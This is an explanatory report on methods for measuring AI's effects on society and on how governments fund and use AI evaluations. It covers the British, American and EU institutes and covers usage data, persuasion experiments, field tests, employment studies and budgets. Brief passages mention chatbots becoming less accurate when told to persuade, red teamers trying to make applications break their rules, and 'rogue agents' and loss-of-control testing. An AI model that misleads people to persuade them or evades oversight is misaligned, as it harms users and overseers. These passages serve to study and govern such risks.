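Reading people's conversations with a model is the most direct way to find out what they use it for, but these conversations contain medical problems, family quarrels and company secrets. Anthropic therefore uses a system called Clio, in which a model summarises each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and a model titles each group. Analysts see only groups large enough to hide any one person.

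*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) compares usage results across AI companies. In November 2025, 36.0 percent of conversations on Claude.ai concerned work typical of computing and mathematical occupations. The figure was 36.6 percent for ChatGPT in an earlier period, but 6.5 percent for Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Part of this gap arises because Microsoft's researchers matched general activities to several occupations at once, which spread conversations more evenly across occupations.

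A minimum group size protects privacy but can hide rare problems. In a sample of a million conversations, a problem that occurs once in every 20,000 would appear about 50 times, so a rule that removes groups smaller than 100 would delete it. Analysts can also learn little about consequences from usage records, which can show that many people ask for legal advice but not whether they win their cases.

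Stein, a researcher at AISI, studied AI agents without using any developer's records. Agents act through tools, which are functions for tasks such as reading a database or sending an email. Many developers publish these tools on public websites in a common format, the Model Context Protocol. Stein collected 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and used a language model to sort them by what they do and the kind of work they support.

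Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of the downloads. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use in 16 months, so a single measurement at the start would soon have been badly out of date.

Fourteen experts checked 100 classifications each. They agreed with the model 81 percent of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts, and 78 percent of the time on the type of work. But they often disagreed with one another about the type of work, so those classifications are less certain.

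Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 programs that contain the tools, and someone may install a tool without using it. On a platform that counts uses, software and other IT tools made up about 80 percent of uses, compared with 90 percent of downloads, which suggests that downloads overrepresent developers. The data are better suited to spotting trends early. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered their own. Stein also tried the method with British financial authorities to track tools that let agents make payments.

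### Chatbots and voters

Surveys can cover people whose chatbot conversations researchers cannot see. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of a representative sample of 2,499 eligible voters, conducted just after the British general election of July 2024. It found that 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of all eligible voters, had used chatbots to research politics or current affairs before the vote.

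With a sample of this size, the sampling error on the 13 percent is only about 1.3 points either way. The wording of the question had a larger effect. When the researchers asked which sources people had used for political information in the previous four weeks, only 9 percent named chatbots. Among the users, 87 percent considered the answers accurate, but a survey can't establish whether they were right.

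The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,147 people. Each person rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale, researched two of the four topics, and then rated the statements again. About half, chosen at random, used a chatbot for their research, and the rest used a search engine. The two topics each person did not research served as a control, because any change in those ratings had to come from something other than the research, such as seeing the statements twice.

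Doing research widened the gap between participants' belief in true and false statements by 0.26 points. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 points (95 percent interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes and search users in about 20.

This is good evidence against a large harm from chatbots, but the title's claim that they work "as effectively" as search is a little too strong. The researchers decided beforehand that a difference of up to 0.05 points would be negligible, and their interval extends well beyond that. The true difference could be up to half the effect of doing any research at all. The models also date from 2024, and people who look up facts for a study may be more careful than people who ask a chatbot in passing.

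### Persuasion experiments

AISI's largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in December. It measured how far a chatbot can change people's views when instructed to, and tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

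On average across its versions, the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points. Instructing it to supply facts and evidence was 27 percent more effective than just telling it to persuade. Giving it information about the user added less than half a point. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They also made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger one by using software to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. A government therefore couldn't prevent AI persuasion by restricting only the largest models.

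Luettgau and colleagues also tried instructing a chatbot to be persuasive and found no extra effect. But they compared it with an ordinary chatbot rather than with no conversation, and their participants were looking up facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are as persuasive as AI, which the *Science* study did not measure. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, which also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

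In the last experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI model each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers by 6.6 pence. A charity using the model therefore gains 21.3 pence per person if it would otherwise have approached nobody, but 14.7 pence if the model replaces its fundraisers.

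Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

These experiments give strong evidence of cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned to conversation partners. They are weaker evidence of what happens outside a paid study, where few people may want to discuss politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes. To estimate the effect on an election, an assessor would also need to know how many voters have such conversations, how often, and whether a small shift on a 100-point scale changes anyone's vote.

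### Field tests

A field test is a compromise between a laboratory experiment and everyday life. NIST set up its ARIA programme to improve societal impact assessments. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

NIST's pilot used three harmless tasks in place of more serious ones. A TV guide had to avoid giving away plots, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect each person's diet, and a travel planner had to avoid inventing facts. NIST tested the applications with fixed prompts, with red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and with ordinary users who chatted until they had the information they needed.

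Annotators then read 508 conversations, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The agency published three examples.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
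| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, but the scores within each row are informative. The meal planner did worst on fixed prompts and best with ordinary users, while the TV guide did the reverse. Fixed prompts alone would have given a tester the wrong idea of how both applications work in practice. The overall score in each example is the highest of the three, which is cautious but hides these differences.

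The annotators' judgements were also uncertain. Before calibration, they saw a broken rule in 185 of 630 clear yes-or-no judgements (29 percent). In the calibrated set, they saw one in 49 of 267 (18 percent). Neither figure measures how often rules are broken in everyday use, because the conversations include deliberate attacks.

ARIA is closer to real life than a benchmark, but it does not yet measure effects on society. NIST's definition of field testing refers to "pseudo-real world conditions". Participants say in a questionnaire how likely they are to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checks whether they cook it or fall ill. NIST's *AI Evaluations* describes a plan to share the pilot's data so that other researchers can develop measures of societal impact. In September 2026 NIST published a manual to help organisations plan evaluations of this kind.

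### Difference-in-differences and young workers

No researcher can randomly give AI to half of an economy. To study employment, economists often use difference-in-differences. They take the change in a group that AI affects and subtract the change over the same period in a group that it hardly affects:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the affected group's values before and after AI arrives, and B₀ and B₁ are the comparison group's. Luettgau and colleagues compare researched and unresearched topics in the same way.

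Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Suppose employment in both groups starts at 100, then falls to 85 in exposed jobs and rises to 105 in the others. The effect is (85 − 100) − (105 − 100) = −20 points, and 85 is 19 percent below 105. The same percentage gap can also appear when employment grows in both groups but more slowly in exposed jobs. For example, if it rises to 105 in exposed jobs and 130 in the others, exposed employment is again about 19 percent lower.

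The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. That is doubtful here, because many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler attribute more of the fall in young people's employment to remote work than to AI. This is plausible, since managers may hesitate to hire beginners who would have to learn the job remotely. The two explanations lead to different predictions, so economists can distinguish between them.

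| Data | If AI is the main cause | If remote work is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs that people do on site | Young people's employment falls here too | It hardly falls |
| Remote jobs with little exposure to AI | It hardly falls | It falls here too |
| Dates of change within each company | The fall follows the introduction of AI | The fall follows the switch to remote work |

Suppose that young people's employment falls by 20 percent in remote jobs exposed to AI, 16 percent in other remote jobs, 5 percent in exposed on-site jobs, and 1 percent in other on-site jobs. Exposure then adds 4 percentage points to the fall whether or not the job is remote, and remote work adds 15 points whether or not the job is exposed. In practice, there may be few exposed on-site jobs, which would make comparisons with them imprecise. Companies that adopt AI first may also differ from the rest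 in other ways.

Wu finds no spike in graduate unemployment. This is consistent with the 19 percent gap, because people who miss out on one job often take another. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 graduates in the labour force work in exposed jobs, and 19 of those jobs disappear. If 15 of the 19 people find other work, unemployment rises by only 0.4 percentage points. A survey of 2,000 graduates with an unemployment rate of around 5 percent has a margin of error of about 1 point, so it would probably miss the change. The people who found other work might still earn less.

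Displaced workers can also distort the comparison group. If they take jobs with little exposure to AI, employment in those jobs rises, and the difference between the two groups overstates the total loss of jobs.

In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of how much AI increases workers' productivity on common tasks. Such experiments help explain why employers might change their hiring, but payroll records linked to data on how each company's staff use AI would be better evidence of the effect on jobs. Most measures of a job's exposure to AI only estimate what AI could do in that job, and AI developers hold much of the data on actual use.

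### Small rates among a billion users

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental distress. In a given week, about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In a service with a billion weekly users, those rates correspond to 700,000 and 1.5 million people. The groups may overlap, so adding the two figures could count some people twice.

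Detection errors could change these totals greatly. A monitor might catch 90 percent of people with suicidal intent and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of everyone else. If it flagged 0.15 percent of people in total, the correction formula for imperfect graders would give a true share of about 0.056 percent, or roughly 560,000 people instead of 1.5 million.

Even a perfectly measured rate would not show that the chatbot caused the distress. People who are already in crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at night. The chatbot's effect depends on how many of the same people would have been suicidal without it.

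| Rate without the chatbot | Effect among a billion users, if the measured rate is 0.15 percent |
|---|---|
| 0.10 percent | 500,000 more people in crisis |
| 0.15 percent | No change |
| 0.20 percent | 500,000 fewer people in crisis |

OpenAI's figures are compatible with all three rows, but they are still useful. A company that knows so many of its users may be in danger has good reason to improve its answers, whatever the cause of their distress.

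To investigate whether heavy chatbot use causes distress or distress causes heavy use, researchers could follow people from before they start using a chatbot and check which comes first. It would be unethical to assign vulnerable people to a chatbot that might harm them, but a company that introduces a new safeguard gradually can choose at random who gets it first and compare them with users who are still waiting.

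### Access to developers' data

Only the developer can run that comparison or count the conversations. Outsiders have four main ways to get such data.

| Route | Advantage | Weakness | Privacy safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | Needs no new law | The company chooses what to release and can stop | Release only totals for large groups |
| Secure research access | Researchers can ask their own questions of detailed records | Approval and set-up take time | Keep the records on a protected system and check every result before it leaves |
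| Legal duty | Also covers unwilling companies | Legislation is slow, and companies may dispute its scope | Limit who may apply, for what purpose and for how long |
| Donated data | Needs no permission from the company | Donors may not be typical users | Get informed consent and remove names before upload |

Much of what outsiders know about how people use chatbots comes from data that companies share voluntarily. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' environmental reporting had almost disappeared within three years, and companies could likewise stop sharing usage data if the results became embarrassing. Companies also choose their own categories, as the differences between Claude.ai and Copilot illustrate.

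Secure access is better for questions about cause, because researchers can follow the same user over time. Statistical offices already let approved researchers work with tax and employment records this way. The checks on results have to cover combinations of tables as well as single ones. If one table reports 50 suicidal users in a town and another that leaves out one street reports 49, anyone can work out that a suicidal user lives on that street. The host can prevent this by adding small random errors to the totals or refusing the second table.

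A legal duty and secure access work well together, because the law can require companies to provide that access. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act obliges very large online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying risks to society. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated the service as a very large platform or search engine. Such a law should also protect users from the state, for example by barring the police and immigration authorities from accessing the research data.

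Users can donate data by exporting their conversations and giving them to researchers, who can also ask about the donors' health, work and opinions. The main difficulty is that people tend to withhold their most sensitive conversations. Suppose 2 percent of users discuss self-harm, and 5 percent of these users donate compared with 20 percent of everyone else. Only about 0.5 percent of donors will then have discussed self-harm, a quarter of the true share. Conversations also mention friends and relatives who never agreed to take part, so software should remove names on the donor's device, and donors should be able to delete any conversation before donating.

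A public body can start without any of these routes. AISI carried out its voter survey, persuasion experiments and study of agent tools without developers' private records. But such methods find too few cases of rare harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15 percent, a survey of 2,499 chatbot users would include only about four people with signs of suicidal intent.

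## How governments pay for evaluations, and what they can do with the results

AISI built its cyber ranges and ran many of its studies of chatbot users itself, but a government can also hire contractors, award grants, offer bounties (prizes for finished work that meets a stated need), or give outside researchers software and computing time. The best choice depends mainly on how precisely the government can describe the work beforehand and how much of it has to stay secret.

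| Channel | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | AISI | Tests of unreleased models, and tests that involve secret or dangerous information | Companies pay specialists more |
| Contract | The EU's tender for AI safety tests | Tests that a regulator can specify in advance | Slow to start and hard to change |
| Grant | AISI's Challenge Fund | Open questions about methods or effects on society | Grantees rarely get confidential access |
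| Bounty | AISI's 2024 bounty for new evaluations | Self-contained tasks that a program can score | Entrants carry the cost of failure |
| Shared software and computing time | AISI's Inspect | Running known tests on many models | Someone still has to pay the researchers |

Answering one question can require several funding channels. To find out whether a new model helps people make pathogens, a government could pay a contractor to write test questions, have its own staff run them on the model before release, and give a university a grant to study whether the scores predict what novices achieve in a laboratory.

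### The British institute's budget

AISI had £66 million in the financial year 2025/26. In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published a spending plan that set aside £60 million for each of the following four years to "maintain current operations", a cash cut of 9 percent. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a real cut of 16 percent. Meanwhile, better models require harder tasks, longer runs and more secure facilities.

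The same plan gives more than twice as much, £131 million in 2026/27, to the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain the country's measurement standards. None of these sums is guaranteed, because DSIT can move money between years and away from programmes that underperform.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, published a year later on 24 October 2026, promises AISI an additional £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to the security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

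HM Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, so it is hard to compare with AISI's annual budget. Spread over three years, it would raise that budget from £60 million to £100 million a year, and over four years to £90 million.

The announcement put £415 million into AI security, 29 percent of it for AISI. Most of the rest pays for defences, such as detecting pathogens and finding weak points in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents. If the unit shares its records, testers could check whether agents misbehave in real incidents the way they do in simulations.

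Research on societal impact gets much less money. HM Treasury promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. A fuller copy of the announcement also lists £23 million over three years, or about £7.7 million a year, for the AI Economics Institute, a government-backed body studying productivity, growth, jobs and living standards. HM Treasury did not explain whether the second sum is part of the first. Payroll data and company surveys are expensive to collect and link, so a dedicated institute makes sense for questions about employment. The institute does not cover emotional reliance on chatbots, and research on that still depends on AISI's budget and on grants.

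### Contracts in the European Union

A public body has to describe the work it wants done before contractors can bid. This suits the EU's AI Office, which needs tests it can use to enforce the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported in spring 2025 that the office would spend €9.08 million on outside help. licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing from that July, puts the estimated value at €9.33 million.

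The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover one type of risk each:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks

The sixth lot pays for software, cloud infrastructure and methods for testing agents.

The contractors for the five risks have similar duties, though the scope varies. They hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how a harm could happen and to set thresholds. They then build new tests that only the Commission may see, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. The office can also order red-teaming or uplift studies, and it receives regular briefings on new models and incidents.

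Setting thresholds before building tests avoids the vagueness of many company safety frameworks. The standard procedure matters because a provider may challenge the AI Office's findings. Unlike a researcher, who can publish a tentative result and revise it later, a regulator that restricts a model because of a test result must be able to explain and repeat the test.

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) names the winners of the first lot. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads a three-year project with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. The project also has three subcontractors. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming for the manipulation lot as a subcontractor.

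The consultancy Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical lot. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) lists partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They will develop a way to model the risks, a technical toolkit for checking compliance, and a system for monitoring risks with regular reports.

An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, so a contractor with an average lot could pay for roughly one such trial and nothing else. The AI Office will therefore probably have to rely on question sets, expert red-teaming and small studies with human participants.

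For its part of the first lot, SecureBio will adapt its Virology Capabilities Test for the Commission, write new tests for biological threats that existing ones miss, and measure how experts perform so that the office can compare models with them (SecureBio, 2026). OpenAI's o3 had already beaten most expert virologists on the existing test, so the new tests will probably be more useful.

SecureBio had already won a contract for such tests from CAISI. Two governments that hire the same specialist avoid paying twice to develop the same expertise, and their results are easier to compare. But a mistake in a shared test could mislead both governments. The office can reduce this risk by asking a second contractor to check a sample of the questions and grading rules.

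The EU's process was slow by the standards of AI development. Bids were due by 25 August 2025, several months after the first announcement. The sociotechnical project started in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. Nobody could have specified in 2025 which tests the models of 2028 would need, so the studies on demand may be the most valuable part of these contracts.

Governments can also contract for evidence without commissioning tests. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) records a £720,000 contract to deliver the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. Stotles' *International Resource* names the supplier as Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The contract required Mila to recruit the necessary experts. A government can use such a contract to specify a report's subject and deadline without specifying its conclusions.

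### Grants for open questions

Grants are better for questions that a government can't turn into a precise order, such as how an AI failure at one bank might spread to others. AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, addressed such problems in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. It gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its Challenge Fund in March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. According to AISI's *Grants*, universities and non-profits in Britain and abroad can apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and must propose research that would not happen without the money. At those grant sizes, the fund can support 25 to 100 projects.

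An applicant first submits a short expression of interest, which AISI assesses within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then work with an AISI researcher on a full application, typically for two weeks, and AISI decides within another four weeks. On this schedule, a team gets an answer in eight to ten weeks, much sooner than bidders for the EU's contracts. AISI can sometimes also help with computing time.

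AI Security Institute (AISI) grants are normally paid monthly in arrears, and only after a team has reported on its milestones. A team that spends £200,000 evenly over a year therefore needs almost £17,000 of its own money to cover the first month. A large university can easily do this, but a new non-profit may not be able to. AISI can make one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances, and routinely offering this to small organisations would give it a wider choice of applicants.

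The Alignment Project is larger. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced its first 60 projects and total funding of £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project, or less if some of the money is for later rounds. The projects concern how to make models behave as their developers intend, so evaluation is only part of the work.

Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the programme's backers. Company money lets AISI support more researchers, but some of them may study the donors' own models. The risk to independence is small, but becomes much greater if donors can choose projects or delay publication. Grant agreements should settle both points before the research begins.

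Grantees usually work with public or openly available models, which suits studies of users, workplaces and test methods. Grants are poorly suited to pre-release testing because a developer may be willing to show an unreleased model to one government institute but not to 60 research groups, and a project that starts months after the application will often miss the release.

### Bounties, software and computing time

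In November 2024 AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous abilities and for agent scaffolds, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A bounty attracts people whom officials would not have thought to hire, and the government pays only for work that meets its standard.

When a government offers a prize, the entrants bear the risk of failure. If the prize is £15,000 and an entrant has a one-in-ten chance of winning, an entry is worth £1,500 on average, and few skilled people would spend a month on it for that. A government can keep good entrants interested by first paying for promising proposals, then awarding the main prize for the finished test.

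A capture-the-flag challenge makes a good bounty task because a program can check whether the solution works. Detailed tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons are better suited to vetted staff or contractors, because an open bounty would encourage strangers to write down dangerous steps and share them.

Shared software makes all the other channels cheaper. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing language models. It handles prompts, tools, long conversations and grading by other models, so researchers don't have to write that code. Inspect Evals followed in November 2024 with dozens of ready-made tests. The tests are most useful for checking someone else's results and for repeating a known test on new models. Because they are public, they may end up in developers' training data, so a regulator still needs private tests.

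Running the tests costs money even when the software is free. A full evaluation of the kind AISI has described runs 107 tasks five times each, for a total of 535 runs. This costs around $5,000 per model at AISI's average of about $10 for a long run, but about $90,000 at $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. A national institute can afford $90,000, but that amount could use up most of a small grant.

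Developers can help by giving free access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, twice the £100 million that HM Treasury is spending on it. Credits are worth less than cash because the lab can spend them only on the donors' models and at the donors' prices. The lab's main job is to detect and monitor biological threats, so the credits create little conflict of interest. An institute that used such credits to test the donors' models would have a greater conflict, since a donor could stop supplying credits after an unwelcome result.

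### The American centre's budget

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, according to ABC News. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that, as of July 2026, this amount had not changed for three years. Five laboratory trials like the one with 153 novices would use nearly all of a year's budget. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the same budget would employ 33 people and leave almost nothing for computing time or contracts.

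Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed at a House hearing that the centre could use more. He said that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty". This would bring in people with recent experience of frontier models, but an evaluator who expects to return to a developer may hesitate to criticise it. Rules about which companies temporary employees may assess would reduce this conflict of interest.

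In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs about $100 million. He proposed that sum in an amendment but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would require. FedScoop reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have supported the amendment.

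The higher figure reappeared in November, when *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, reported that the bill would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It also reported that Obernolte hoped the House would pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Either the sponsors have raised the amount since the summer, or the two reports concern different texts. The money is still only a proposal in both cases, and even if a law authorised it, Congress would have to approve the spending separately.

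### Access and legal power

A larger budget doesn't entitle a public body to test a model, and a worrying result doesn't entitle it to act.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to demand access where necessary |
| Usual time of testing | Before or after release | Before or after release | Mainly after a model reaches the EU market |
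| Response to a bad result | Warn the developer, advise ministers, publish | Warn the developer, advise other agencies | Require safeguards, restrict the model, fine the provider |

Developers have given the British and American institutes access to unreleased models because they benefit from the testing. They get free help from specialists, some of whom know about classified threats, and can fix problems before the public finds them. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. But a developer can refuse access or allow too little time for testing, and neither institute has the legal power to stop a release.

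In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave security officials a larger role in American testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials thought the order directed a new group to do work CAISI was already doing. Analysts expected companies to reconsider their release plans if security officials might judge a model risky and delay it. Even without a formal veto, such a process can put considerable pressure on a developer, especially one that wants government contracts.

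The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can request documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to check compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The Commission can then require the provider to follow the rules, reduce the risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

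The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a provider solely for refusing access for an evaluation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, about 66 times the announced value of the whole testing tender.

Outside experts can help start this process. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent specialists to a scientific panel that alerts the AI Office to systemic risks and advises it on evaluation methods. The office decides whether to investigate, but it would find a formal warning from the panel awkward to ignore.

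These powers are new. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen as saying that requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. The office had more than 140 staff at the time, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. A unit of that size can't examine every important model closely, which is one reason for the contracts.

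Politics may also limit how the office uses its powers. An investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, summarised by the Future of Life Institute, pointed to a Trump administration order threatening tariffs against countries that fine American technology companies. A large fine could therefore cost Europe more in lost trade than the fine raises. Requiring a specific safeguard may be easier to defend than a fine, and it addresses the danger more directly.

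The EU's AI Office can compel a provider to cooperate, but the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the EU market, by which time users may already have access to a dangerous ability. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States can find the same ability earlier, but they have to persuade the developer to respond. A law requiring developers to give publicly funded testers access for a minimum number of days before release would give those testers early access they could depend on.

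### Secrecy and independence in Washington

A public tester must also be able to report its findings. CAISI lost much of that ability in 2026. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. In May officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Hindustan Times reports that in June officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the executive order.

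Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had pushed for security to count for more in model evaluation. There is a good case for some secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability helps criminals choose their tools, and it could show a foreign government what American testers can detect. Secrecy also lets testers use classified information about real attackers. CAISI continued to evaluate models and work with other agencies after the halt, so its findings could still influence decisions inside the government.

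However, these reasons apply to tasks, transcripts and technical details much more than to overall conclusions. AISI published the success rates, costs and main limitations of its Zero Energy tests without giving readers a method of attack. CAISSI could name each model it has tested, describe the threat model and the level of access, and state its conclusion. If a result exposed an urgent weakness, CAISSI could delay publication until the developer had fixed it, as security researchers often do with flaws in ordinary software.

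If the centre publishes nothing, the public loses useful information even when most results are good. Suppose the centre tests ten models and finds a serious problem in two. Publishing its conclusions would tell customers which eight passed. Without them, customers can infer at most that each model has a 20 percent chance of being one of the two, and only if they know how many of the ten failed. The developers of the eight good models lose too. This may be one reason OpenAI has asked the government to strengthen the centre, although OpenAI may also prefer a tester it knows to a new process run by security agencies.

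The halt had at least one exception, the joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. One publication doesn't prove that politics decided what the centre could release. But if the centre kept reporting the abilities of Chinese models while withholding separate assessments of American ones, readers couldn't tell whether the selection reflected security or commercial interests.

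Congress began asking about the missing reports in August. In November, ABC News, citing two former government officials, said that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The director appointed after the April dismissal had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was running the centre on an acting basis.

Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that the hope is for such institutions to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts make policy in the public interest. The article compares the centre with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. This comparison supports publishing the conclusions of AI tests, but it doesn't extend to every detail, because some details could help an attacker, whereas crash data don't help anyone cause accidents.

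Closer ties to the president could still give the centre more influence over other agencies and companies. The informality of the arrangement is more troubling than the contact itself, because nobody outside will know if an official privately asks for a finding to be softened. Written instructions, a record of changes to each report and a director with a fixed term would make interference easier to detect. Establishing the centre in law, as H.R. 9363 would, makes it harder to abolish, but the law protects the centre's findings only if it also gives the centre a right to publish them.

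Similar risks exist in Britain, where AISI is also part of the government. AISI has continued to publish, including about its own failed test in July, and that record is better evidence of its independence than its place in government. The record could change under another prime minister unless Parliament protects it.

iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the White House met AI developers in December to discuss the voluntary accord they had signed in September. The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee that will assess their compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on AI.

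## Whether public money should pay, and for which evaluations first

The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 promised to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safety controls. If the companies keep that promise, taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay for testing as well. The usual case for public funding has four premises, each supporting a different kind of spending: the results benefit people who don't pay for them, developers have a conflict of interest, some tests need classified knowledge, and only a common tester can compare companies fairly.

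### The case for public funding

AISI's warning about Zero Energy is useful to every organisation with a similar network, and one organisation's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Suppose a test costs £400,000 and saves 10,000 companies £100 each. It is worth £1 million in total, but no single company would pay for it.

Private funders choose the tests they want, and a developer gains little from a published warning about its own model. This weakens the objection that developers benefit too, since customers prefer models they trust, and that private money has already paid for major studies, including the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The public benefits from an evaluation only if people hear about the result or if it leads someone to remove a danger. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns on AI policy, made a similar point about the American review process in a coalition letter that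 asked President Trump to publish the framework for it.

Developers have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own models, because finding a serious danger may mean they have to delay the release or pay for more safeguards. This doesn't prove they are dishonest, and some have published embarrassing findings, as Anthropic did about Mythos 5. Developers would also suffer if their models caused a disaster, but they would bear only part of the harm, so they have less reason than the public to look for dangers.

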